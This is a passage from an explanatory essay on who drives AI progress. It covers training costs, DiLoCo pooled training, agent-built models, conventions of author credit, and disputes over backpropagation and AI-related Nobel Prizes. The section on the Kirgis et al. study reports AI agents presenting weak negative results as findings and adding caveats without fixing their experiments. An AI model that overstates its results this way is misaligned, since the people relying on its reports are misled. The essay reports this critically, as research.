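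The missing research can cost more than the final training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went on research and experiments, and only a minority on the final training of released models. These are outside estimates, and OpenAI may differ from DeepSeek, but they suggest that Barnett's omission of failures is a large one, at least for the biggest laboratories.

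More recent claims of cheap training need the same care. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly half a million dollars. It then spent about 4 million dollars on a larger run and reported a better result than any public base model. Magic ran these tests itself, and they measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to how useful it is. The costs also cover only the training runs, not the work behind the long series of improvements to which Magic attributes its efficiency. The company had raised more than 400 million dollars from investors by 2024.

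Companies trained nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Epoch AI compiles the underlying list, and counts a model as notable for reasons such as a record score, many citations or wide use. The list is good evidence of who can build at full scale, but because expensive systems meet these criteria more easily and the list counts finished models rather than the ideas inside them, it is poor evidence of who makes discoveries.

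### Pooling chips over the internet

Small groups that cannot afford a large training run alone might combine their hardware, but ordinary training makes this difficult. Each machine works on a different part of the data, and after every step the machines exchange the changes they have calculated so that their copies of the model stay identical. Special cables make this exchange fast inside a data centre, but over the internet it can take far longer than the calculation.

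DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges rare. It works as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each participant trains alone for a fixed number of steps, typically 500, using AdamW. Participant k ends up with its own weights, θ_k.
3. Each one calculates how far its weights have moved, θ − θ_k, and sends that to the others.
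4. The participants average these differences over all K of them:

   Δ = (1/K) · Σ (θ − θ_k)

5. A second optimizer treats Δ as if it were the direction from a single training step and updates the shared weights. It keeps a running total of past directions, so changes that most participants agree on build up over successive rounds.
6. Everyone downloads the new weights and begins again.

The saving is easy to calculate. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes 160 seconds. Suppose that eight sites with eight H100s each share a batch of a million tokens. Each step then requires about 2.3 seconds of calculation. If the sites exchanged data after every step, they would spend almost 99 percent of their time waiting. With an exchange every 500 steps, the delay averages 0.32 seconds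 a step, or about 12 percent of the total. (Real exchanges take somewhat longer, because each site also has to receive the result.)

Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight participants and models of up to 400 million weights. It did as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 machines across three continents. The machines exchanged data every 100 steps and compressed each number to one byte. Training on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V3's total.

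Pooled training runs have grown quickly. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes what appears to be the largest so far, a model with 72 billion weights. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per weight takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Frontier training has also grown quickly, and Barnett's figures imply that frontier models in 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 16 to 160 times as much.

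Memory is an obstacle too, along with slow connections. In the basic version of DiLoCo, each participant holds the whole model, and training with AdamW takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. That comes to 160 gigabytes for a model with 10 billion weights, and more than 1,100 for one with 72 billion. A gaming computer has far too little memory for either model, and a machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips has too little for the larger one. The participants therefore tend to be organisations with data-centre hardware. Someone still has to pay for the computing time, but DiLoCo lets participants share the cost without putting all the chips in one building.

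### AI agents in place of staff

Building a model takes skilled people as well as money for chips. GPT-3 needed seven people just to write the large-scale models and training software. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run programs over many steps, might now do much of that work.

Mirendil, a Silicon Valley start-up, made the boldest claim of this kind in October 2026, when it announced that one researcher, working with agents, had pre-trained a coding model called Mirendil-Base from scratch. According to Mirendil (2026), this took three and a half months and less than 10 million dollars of compute. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reports in *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) that the model has between 100 and 500 billion weights and that agents wrote more than 99 percent of its code. The agents started with an empty project and general libraries such as PyTorch, and consulted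 popular open-source projects as examples. The researcher chose what to try, decided which results to trust and stepped in when necessary.

The training data came from public sources such as GitHub and the open web. Mirendil says it bought no data, used no synthetic text and did not train on another model's output. The project therefore depended heavily on openly released material, mostly code and data rather than model weights.

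Mirendil's evidence of its model's quality is a test of how well the model predicts code in seven outside repositories that were not in its training data. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) reports that the model came second to Kimi K3 on average, ahead of GLM-5.3 and the base versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's 550-billion-weight Nemotron. Mirendil ran the test and chose the competitors, and press coverage repeats the results without an independent check. Predicting the next piece of code is also easier to measure than finishing a programming job, and a model that predicts code well may still need a lot of further training before it is useful for whole jobs.

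According to 字母榜, the budget covers the agents' use of language models, the data processing and all the research experiments as well as the training, which makes it more complete than DeepSeek's figure. It is still large. At 2 dollars an hour, 10 million dollars pays for 5 million chip-hours, which is nearly twice what DeepSeek-V3 took and equals about 2,000 chips running continuously for three and a half months. Mirendil-Base seems to have cut the number of staff, but its single author is no evidence that a person without funding could do the same.

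The company behind the project also had plenty of money and experience. According to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*, one founder, Behnam Neyshabur, led a team at Anthropic that worked on scientific reasoning, after more than five years at Google DeepMind, and another, Harsh Mehta, was a senior research scientist at Anthropic. In November 2026 Mirendil announced that it had raised 1 billion dollars, with Google among the investors. Kleiner Perkins, one of the firms that led the investment, writes in *mirendil building the system that builds systems* that the goal is to put frontier research "in everyone's hands". Mirendil and its investors have a commercial reason to say that one person is enough, because Mirendil is developing a product that lets customers work this way.

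字母榜 is more sceptical and concludes that the barrier to entry has hardly fallen. That seems right for people who lack money or chips, though it may be too pessimistic for a company or institute that has both but cannot hire engineers who know how to pre-train a model. Mirendil itself expects compute, data and the researcher's judgement to become the main constraints.

Agents do much worse when they have to supply the judgement themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

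The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, rented GPUs and internet access. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents managed the engineering with little help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, but otherwise helped only with matters such as credentials, a longer deadline and a request for clearer writing. The agents' first ideas also resembled the original authors' ideas. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. One agent had planned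 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

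Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had reasons to be strict, since they knew that an AI system had written the papers and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews, and the agents' logs for one of the papers, so that others can check the verdicts. Twelve of the collaborators had estimated beforehand the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30 percent. Nearly all expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did not.

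Much of the difference between this result and Mirendil's probably comes from the type of work. In pre-training, an agent can use the loss to check whether a change helped, and Mirendil's researcher could stop a bad line of work. Kirgis's agents had neither advantage. Agents have done better on other tasks with a clear score. Prime Intellect reported in 2026 that agents beat its human baseline at speeding up the training of a small GPT-2, the kind of contest that led to Muon. But in PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours on a single H100 to improve a small language model, Import AI describes their work as technically competent but short of what humans achieve.

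For a small group with a good idea, agents could therefore reduce the need for engineers well before agents can choose what to research. Kirgis and colleagues do not treat the present limits as permanent, and they plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and better software for running the agents.

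## How credit for joint work is divided

Counts of the people behind an advance usually rely on a paper's author list, because for most research that is the record of who did the work. Committees also use author lists to decide whom to hire, fund and honour, which gives researchers a reason to argue over them. An author list can therefore be a poor guide to how many people a discovery took or which of them had the idea.

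### Author order

The order of authors' names on a paper means different things in different fields. Biologists usually give most of the credit to the first and last authors. *Gender differences, academic patenting, and tenure-track reform in China* describes a similar convention in parts of medicine, where readers assume the first author was the main contributor and the last led the project. AI papers mostly follow this pattern. Some physical sciences list authors by size of contribution, largest first, while experimental particle physicists list them alphabetically, so an outsider cannot tell from the order who did what.

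Even people who know the conventions do not always follow them when they award honours. Shen and Barabási (2014), in *Collective credit allocation in science*, point out that one winner of the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics was listed third of nine authors and the other first of five.

Anyone who ranks researchers by their papers has to turn the list into numbers. Giving every author full credit rewards people for joining large teams. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price wanted to divide the credit equally unless there was evidence against it, partly to discourage authors from adding names, as *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* recounts. Harmonic counting uses the order instead. With n authors, the one in position r gets

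share = (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

For eight authors, that comes to 37 percent for the first and 5 percent for the last.

The transformer paper had eight authors, with Ashish Vaswani first and Illia Polosukhin last. According to a note on its first page, all eight contributed equally and the order was random. Harmonic counting, which gives less credit to authors listed later, would give Vaswani eight times as much credit as Polosukhin, although according to the note the two designed and built the first transformer models together.

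### Statements of who did what

In the same note, Vaswani and colleagues describe each person's part. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention and started the effort to test the idea. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled attention formula, several attention heads in parallel and the method of marking word positions. Niki Parmar built, tuned and evaluated many variants of the model. Llion Jones tried other variants and was responsible for the first codebase, running the model efficiently and the visualisations. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent long days working on the replacement codebase, which greatly improved the results and sped up the research.

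This account is far more useful to a historian than the author list, but it comes from the team itself, and "equal contribution" may have been chosen as much to avoid an argument as to measure each person's work. The account has also had little effect on how people refer to the paper, since most citations read "Vaswani et al." and name only the person listed first by chance.

Many journals now ask for such statements in a standard form, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT. NISO (2022), a US body that writes standards for publishing and libraries, developed it as a formal standard, which the American National Standards Institute approved in January 2022. The list has 14 roles:

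- conceptualization, methodology, investigation, formal analysis and validation;
- software, data curation, resources and visualization;
- writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing;
- supervision, project administration and funding acquisition.

A person can have several CRediT roles, and Dublin Core, an organisation that works on standards for describing documents, notes that authors may also mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting. The list of roles was meant to complement authorship, not replace it. Standard roles let readers compare thousands of papers, but they leave out detail. Uszkoreit would get "conceptualization" and Shazeer "methodology", but those labels wouldn't show which parts of the transformer were Shazeer's.

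Company reports on large models can have hundreds or even thousands of authors. In its first Gemini report, in 2023, Google sorted people into leads, core contributors and contributors, and listed the names within each group in random order. OpenAI asked readers to cite its GPT-4 report under the company's name and listed people by area of work at the end. The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors, and the first-name initials of the first 43 spell out "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash". People cite that report as "Comanici et al.", and Gheorghe Comanici is listed first at least partly because his first name begins with G.

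A list of 3,000 names makes it less likely that someone who helped goes unmentioned, but it indicates almost nothing about how many people did the central work. It therefore doesn't prove that a new idea in AI now needs 3,000 people.

### Simultaneous discovery and fame

Separate groups often reach the same result without knowing of each other. Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, called these cases "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton noted that scholars had been rediscovering the idea of multiples for centuries. He argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem.

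In 1961 he had gone further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so it is the ones made only once that need explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose results remained unknown after his death until other people rediscovered them. The hypothesis is hard to test because researchers usually drop a problem when someone else publishes the answer. A discovery made only once may therefore be one that nobody else could have made or one that other groups were about to make.

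AI research also has clear cases of independent discovery. In 2023, a hobbyist and researchers at Meta separately found the same trick for extending the length of text a language model can handle. If Merton was right, a small group that makes a discovery first has usually brought it forward by some months or years, and others would have made it anyway. That still has value, but less than the usual story of a lone breakthrough implies.

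When two people make the same discovery, the better-known one tends to get the credit. Merton named this tendency in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. His main evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One physicist told her, "The world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit." Another recalled that before he was famous, he was annoyed when a well-known physicist got the credit for something he had also worked out. He suspected that he was now getting credit for other people's ideas.

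Joint papers produce the same effect, because readers remember the name they already know. Several laureates tried to counteract it by putting a junior colleague first or leaving their own names off. But people sometimes credited the laureate even when the junior colleague came first, and a paper with only unknown names on it might go unread. Merton cites an estimate that a chemist read only about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so a famous name helped readers choose. He concluded that the effect is unfair to individuals but may help new findings spread.

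The laureates had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since they were describing an injustice that benefited them. But they were recalling their own careers, and interviews cannot establish how much of a famous scientist's extra credit is undeserved. The paper was also an example of what it described. Merton was its only author, but he later acknowledged that Zuckerman should have been a co-author because he had used so much of her material.

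Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, gave the neglect of women scientists a related name, the Matilda effect, after the American suffragist Matilda J. Gage.

In 1980, the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed what is known as Stigler's law, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Abraham de Moivre, for example, described the Gaussian distribution decades before Carl Friedrich Gauss was born. Stigler observed that working scientists choose the names, often long after the discovery, and that few of them know the history and they tend to pick someone eminent. He attributed the law to the sociologist Robert Merton so that it would apply to itself. Most AI methods have descriptive names, such as "transformer" or "dropout", that don't credit anyone, but researchers may still all cite a later, more famous paper for a method instead of the one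 that introduced it.

### Inferring credit from citations

Shen and Barabási tried to measure how a field divides credit among co-authors without relying on author order. Their assumption is that readers treat a paper as part of somebody's body of work, and reveal whose by what else they cite with it. The method has four steps:

1. Find every paper that cites the joint paper.
2. List everything those papers cite, including the joint paper itself. For each item j on the list, count how many of them cite it together with the joint paper. This is its strength, s_j.
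3. Divide one unit of credit for each item equally among its authors. Author i's part is A_ij, which is zero if author i did not write it.
4. Multiply and add up:

   c_i = Σ_j A_ij · s_j

Dividing each author's total by the sum of the totals for the joint paper's authors gives the shares.

Suppose that ten papers cite a paper by X and Y, and that six of the ten also cite a paper by Y alone.

| Cited paper | Strength | Credit to X | Credit to Y |
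|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by X and Y | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Paper by Y alone | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 5 | 11 |
| Share | | 31% | 69% |

Y gets more than twice as much credit as X for the same paper. If eight of the ten had also cited a paper by X alone, X would have 13 points to Y's 11 and get 54 percent of the credit.

To check the method, Shen and Barabási applied it to 63 Nobel-winning papers with more than one author, in physics, chemistry and medicine. For a paper with k laureates, they checked whether the laureates were the k authors with the highest shares of credit. This was true for 51 papers, or 81 percent. For example, the method gave Albert Fert, third of nine authors on a 1988 physics paper, 24 percent of the credit, and none of his co-authors more than 12 percent.

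The failures are instructive too. Steven Chu shared the 1997 physics prize for work that included a 1985 paper on cooling atoms with lasers, but the method gives him 24 percent of the credit for it and his co-author Arthur Ashkin 40 percent. Ashkin had already published important papers on moving particles with light, and later authors often cited those together with the joint one. Just after publication he had nearly all the credit. Chu's share grew as he did more work of his own, much as the laureates had told Zuckerman that junior colleagues can recover credit later. (Ashkin won a Nobel Prize in 2018, aged 96.)

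A match with the Nobel committee does not show that the credit went to the right person. The committee and the scientists who write later papers belong to the same community and may share its mistakes. The 1974 physics prize for the discovery of pulsars went to Antony Hewish but not to Jocelyn Bell, the student who first noticed the signal, and many physicists thought that unjust. The method gives Hewish 25 percent and Bell 19 percent. These scores support the committee's choice only if citations reflect what Bell did. A student with few other papers would get a low score whatever her contribution. Shen and Barabási stress that they measure perceived credit and that young scientists are at a disadvantage.

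Success also increases a researcher's calculated share of credit, and most laureates' shares rose after the prize. Mazloumian, Eom and colleagues (2011) found in *How Citation Boosts Promote Scientific Paradigm Shifts and Nobel Prizes* that a landmark paper also increases citations to its author's earlier work. The credit-sharing method would probably favour Shazeer if applied to the transformer paper, because people who cite that paper often cite his other work on language models. It might give much less to Uszkoreit, whom the team credited with the original proposal.

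### People missing from the author list

Citation analysis cannot identify contributors who were never named, so Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022), in *Women are credited less in science than men*, used payroll records from 57 US college campuses. They counted everyone paid from the same lead scientist's grants between 2013 and 2016 as a team, which gave them 128,859 people in 9,778 teams. They then matched the teams to 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents and checked which members were named on them.

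Only 17 percent of these people were named on any article or patent in the period. The figure was 46 percent for faculty members and 9 percent for research staff. Some of the others may have contributed nothing to the published work, but gaps this large suggest that author lists understate how many people research takes. A paper with three authors may have come from a team of 15. This also weakens the statistical studies of team size, all of which count names.

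Women made up 48 percent of the workforce and 35 percent of the authors, partly because more of them were in junior posts. Ross and colleagues treated each team member as a potential author of each of the team's articles and patents, and compared men and women in the same team with the same job title, time worked and publication date. Women were still 13 percent less likely to be named on an article and 58 percent less likely to be named on a patent. The gaps are small in absolute terms, at 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, because the average member was named on only about 3 percent of the team's output. There was no significant gap for articles with no citations, but it was about 20 percent for articles with 25 citations.

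In a 2023 author correction, the team changed its description of the results by field. It had originally called the gap significant in 9 of 13 fields for articles and 5 of 13 for patents. It now says the gap "remains" in 9 of 13 fields for articles and 8 of 13 for patents.

Payroll records show that someone worked for a team, but not what they did for a particular paper. The researchers therefore also surveyed published scientists, and 43 percent of the women and 38 percent of the men said they had been left off a paper they had contributed to. Among those who gave a reason, 49 percent of women and 39 percent of men said others had underestimated their work. Men were more likely to say they had not done enough to deserve authorship. Only 2,660 of the 28,000 people contacted replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Still, the survey results are consistent with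 the payroll data. Neither source covers AI companies, whose payrolls are private.

### Prizes for three and papers by one

Prizes leave out more people than author lists do. Alfred Nobel's will refers to "the person" who made the most important discovery in each science, but an 1898 settlement with his heirs allowed a prize to be divided into as many as three parts. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, an early handbook, describes a prize for joint work as going to all the participants in common. The Nobel Foundation's current statutes are stricter, limiting a prize to two works and three people, all of whom must be alive when it is announced.

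Six physicists published the theory of the Higgs boson in three papers in 1964. Robert Brout, one of the six, had died by the time the theory won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2013, which left five candidates for a prize that at most three people can share. The committee chose two, Peter Higgs and François Englert. According to Shen and Barabási, citations put Higgs first and Tom Kibble second, ahead of Englert, so the limit of three cannot explain why Kibble did not share the prize.

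Merton compared the people such limits exclude to occupants of a "41st chair", a reference to the French Academy, which has only 40 seats and never gave one to René Descartes or Marcel Proust. Such limits exclude more people as teams grow. AlphaFold 2 had 34 authors, two of whom shared in the 2024 chemistry prize. The Nobel Foundation's general statutes let each awarding body decide whether to honour an institution, so they would allow a science committee to recognise a whole laboratory. Although the Peace Prize has often gone to organisations, the science committees have always chosen individuals.

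Some mathematicians tried the opposite approach and gave up individual credit. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge invited readers of his blog to work together on a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. According to the theorem, a player who fills any fixed share, however small, of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and found the main outline of a proof. They published it under the name D. H. J. Polymath, with initials taken from the theorem.

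The collective name, which later Polymath projects also used, meant the participants didn't have to decide whether a comment that led nowhere but gave someone else an idea deserved authorship. The original discussion is still public, so anyone can check who contributed what. This arrangement suits established professors better than students, who need papers in their own names to get a job and cannot expect a hiring committee to read 800 comments. A collective name also does not prevent the Matthew effect, because people still tend to associate the project with Gowers and Terence Tao, its most famous participants.

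### Maintainers, data builders and testers

Like Polymath, open projects in AI usually keep a public record of who did what. A code repository stores each change with the name or pseudonym of the person who made it. But the number of changes is a crude measure of contribution. Finding a fault that takes one line to fix may take a week, while reformatting 10,000 lines may take a minute. Reviewing other people's code and answering users' questions may add no lines.

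Academic credit comes mostly from papers, but a maintainer's work often begins after the paper is out. The 2019 paper on PyTorch has 21 authors, though thousands of people have contributed code to the software. Researchers who cite that paper give no credit to a later contributor who spent 2024 keeping the software working on new chips. The *Journal of Open Source Software*, founded in 2016, publishes short papers about programs so that others can cite their developers. Projects can also add a file that tells users whom to cite, and update it as people join. Both measures help only if researchers cite the software they use, and many do not. CRediT has roles for software, data curation and validation, but Dublin Core describes its use beyond journal articles as only a possibility.

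People who design a dataset get more credit than people who label it. NeurIPS has had a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks since 2021, so a dataset can now earn its designers a publication at a leading conference. The 49,000 people who labelled ImageNet got small payments and no authorship. DeepSeek gives annotators more credit, and its report on DeepSeek-V3 names them in a separate list alongside the researchers and engineers. How a project values these jobs may also affect men and women differently. In the survey by Ross and colleagues, 44 percent of women and 37 percent of men had curated data for a recent paper, while 12 percent of women and 18 percent of men had written software.

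Testers probably get the least credit. Over 3,000 people reported problems with the Apache web server, and each such report usually earns its author a line in a public log. Some projects use a program called All Contributors to list people on the front page for reporting bugs, translating or answering questions, as well as for writing code. Keller Jordan's contest in fast training goes further, with a public table that lists each record time and the people who achieved it. This works because every entry has a measured result, but nobody has a comparable number for a year of answering questions or a bug report that saved another team a month.

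## Disputes over who deserves credit for AI advances

The longest-running dispute over credit in AI concerns backpropagation, the calculation that makes it practical to train networks with many layers. At each step of training, backpropagation works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, using one forward pass and one backward pass for all the weights together. Changing the weights one at a time and running the model again after each change would take 7 billion extra runs per step for a model with 7 billion weights.

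It does this with the chain rule from calculus. Take a network with two weights, where h = w₁x, y = w₂h and the loss is L = (y − t)², with t the right answer. If x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and t = 3, the output is 1 and the loss is 4. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies as it goes:

∂L/∂y = 2(y − t) = −4
∂L/∂w₂ = −4 · h = −2
∂L/∂h = −4 · w₂ = −8
∂L/∂w₁ = −8 · x = −8

The results for both weights are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss, and w₁ has four times the effect of w₂. The method takes little compute because each line reuses an earlier one, however many layers there are. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, two in the forward run and four in the backward pass.

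### Who invented backpropagation

Engineers working on control problems, such as finding the best flight path, had a method closely related to backpropagation by about 1960. Liu writes in *backstory of backpropagation* that slightly generalising a technique control theorists already knew in the 1950s would have produced backpropagation.

Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient general version of backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, along with a working program. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up in long calculations and did not mention neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish, and an English article followed in 1976. Paul Werbos discussed using the method for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis and published an application to them in 1982. Liu reports that Werbos dated his own version to 1971 and spent years trying to publish it.

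David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version of backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) says that they "reinvented" a scheme that others had already applied to related problems. It gives more weight to their use of the scheme to train networks with a hidden layer (units between the input and the output) on tasks that are impossible without one. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had pointed out this limitation in 1969, using the example of deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

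In one of the 1986 experiments, a network learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. It trained on 100 of the 104 facts and answered the other four correctly. Some of its hidden units came to represent generation and nationality, although neither was explicitly given to the network.

Linnainmaa has the best claim to backpropagation as a general method, Werbos to its use in neural networks, and the 1986 team to showing why it was useful. Liu says that Linnainmaa has "priority but no paternity", since his work had little to do with how neural network researchers adopted the method. Yann LeCun and David Parker had each published a version in 1985, so researchers would probably have adopted backpropagation without the 1986 team, but later.

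Hinton agrees that he did not invent backpropagation. Synced (2020) quotes him as saying that press reports crediting him with the invention were "completely wrong" and that he had received too much credit for it. He described his main contribution as showing that networks could use the method to learn their own representations of data, as in the family tree experiment.

At each stage, one to three people did the work without unusual computing power, which supports the claim that small groups can find major ideas. Linnainmaa's thesis was available to anyone who could read it, but neural network researchers still did not notice it.

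### The 2018 Turing Award

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the 2018 Turing Award to Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for conceptual and engineering work that made deep neural networks central to computing. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed LSTM with Sepp Hochreiter, has argued ever since that the three failed to cite the earlier inventors of much of this work. Some of those inventors worked in his own group, and he acknowledges that promoting the group's work can look like a conflict of interest.

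His complaint about backpropagation predates the award. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he wrote that a 2015 survey by the three laureates cited their own papers on the method and a few others, but left out the people he regards as its inventors, Linnainmaa and the control theorists. This is a fair criticism of the survey but a weaker one of the award, because ACM credited Hinton with demonstrating what backpropagation could do for neural networks, which the 1986 paper did.

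ACM also credited LeCun with developing convolutional networks, but Schmidhuber points out that Kunihiko Fukushima had published the basic architecture in 1979. Fukushima has priority for the architecture, though LeCun has a strong claim to have made it useful. Fukushima's network did not learn by backpropagation, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that several American banks used the later design by LeCun and his colleagues to read handwritten digits on cheques.

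A third objection concerns AlexNet, which ACM listed among Hinton's achievements. Dan Cireșan and others in Schmidhuber's group had already trained convolutional networks on graphics processors and won several image recognition contests with them, starting in 2011. The AlexNet paper cites their work. They have a good claim to have won contests with such networks first, and to have had some influence. AlexNet had a larger effect because it won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a much bigger and more varied test than the earlier contests.

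Schmidhuber also says that he published a form of the transformer in 1991. His system had one network that quickly reprogrammed the weights W of another. In modern notation, it stores a value v under a key k by adding their product to W, then uses a query q to get information out:

W ← W + v kᵀ
Wq = Σ v_i (k_i · q)

The second line is a weighted sum of the stored values, with weights that depend on how well each key matches the query. Apart from scaling, it is the transformer's attention formula without softmax, as Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed in 2021. But akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, notes that the 2017 team combined scaled attention, several heads, information about position and a training recipe in a form that suited modern chips and worked on real text. The 1991 work anticipated an important part of the transformer, though that does not show that the transformer's designers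 got the idea from Schmidhuber. They said they were building on an attention mechanism that came from Bengio's group.

The dispute over generative adversarial networks, for which ACM credited Bengio's group, is about how similar two methods must be for the earlier one to deserve credit. In these systems, one network makes fake images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. In 1990, Schmidhuber had described a system in which one network chose actions, another predicted their results, and the first earned a reward when the second was wrong. Both systems set one network's success against the other's, but only the later one was a practical way to generate realistic images. In their paper, Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and their co-authors listed the differences between their method and another of Schmidhuber's, from 1992.

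LeCun told *The New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber kept claiming credit he did not deserve, but he did not discuss any particular paper in this reply. Schmidhuber is right about the dates of several methods, and often right that the laureates should have cited them. His argument is much weaker when he treats an earlier date as proof that the later work added little.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

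The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial ...". In explaining the award, the academy mostly cited work other than backpropagation.

Hopfield described a network in 1982 that can restore a damaged pattern, such as a misspelled word. Each unit i has a state s_i of 0 or 1. Taking the units in random order, the network adds up the signals from the others, h_i = Σ w_ij s_j, and sets the unit to 1 if the sum is positive and to 0 otherwise. No update can raise the quantity

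E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j

where the sum covers each pair of units once. Physicists use the same formula for the energy of a magnet. The stored patterns are low points of E, so a network that starts with a damaged pattern moves downhill until it reaches a stored one nearby.

Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others added randomness with the Boltzmann machine, which enters each state with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T acts as a temperature. At T = 1, a state is about 7.4 times as likely as one whose energy is higher by 2. Training adjusts the weights until the likely states resemble the training data, and the machine can then produce new examples. The committee says the original was of limited practical use and gives Hinton more credit for a simplified version, which he and two colleagues used in 2006 to pretrain deep networks one layer at a time before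 training them with backpropagation.

In a mailing-list thread, *IAIFI Research Panel* (Bradford and Juergen, 2025), Schmidhuber called Hopfield and Hinton's award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He wrote that the two laureates had republished methods from Shun-ichi Amari in Japan and Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine without citing them, and that neither had created any of the important algorithms of modern AI.

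Amari published a network of Hopfield's kind in 1972, so Schmidhuber is right that Hopfield was not the first. The Nobel committee lists Amari's paper in its references, as one of six earlier works on such networks, but does not name him in the text. It emphasises Hopfield's use of physics to show how a large collection of simple units can store memories. The committee's history does not mention Ivakhnenko, who with a colleague trained deep networks layer by layer in 1965. Hinton's method also trained networks layer by layer, but differed in first learning from unlabelled data.

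An earlier date alone doesn't justify calling this plagiarism. Schmidhuber argues that the laureates' continued failure to cite the earlier work turned a possibly innocent oversight into a deliberate one. Such a failure would be poor scholarship, but it can't show where the laureates got their ideas. Researchers in different fields can easily find the same method independently, as they did with backpropagation.

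Others have criticised the committee without making that accusation. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus argues that Werbos developed backpropagation first and merely failed to market it. He also finds it unclear what Hinton won for or how it advanced physics. He quotes Steve Hanson, a long-time defender of Hinton, as agreeing that the committee did not know the field's history very well.

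Marcus's doubt about the reason for the prize seems justified. Builders of today's leading systems use backpropagation, but not Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines, and the committee says that other methods later replaced Hinton's layer-by-layer pretraining. That work influenced the field by giving researchers confidence in deep networks when many had given up on them, but it is harder to call it a breakthrough if that means a method later builders adopted.

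### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry

Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins, and the other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold 2. At most three people can share a Nobel Prize, so with Baker as one of the winners, it could go to at most two of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 34 authors.

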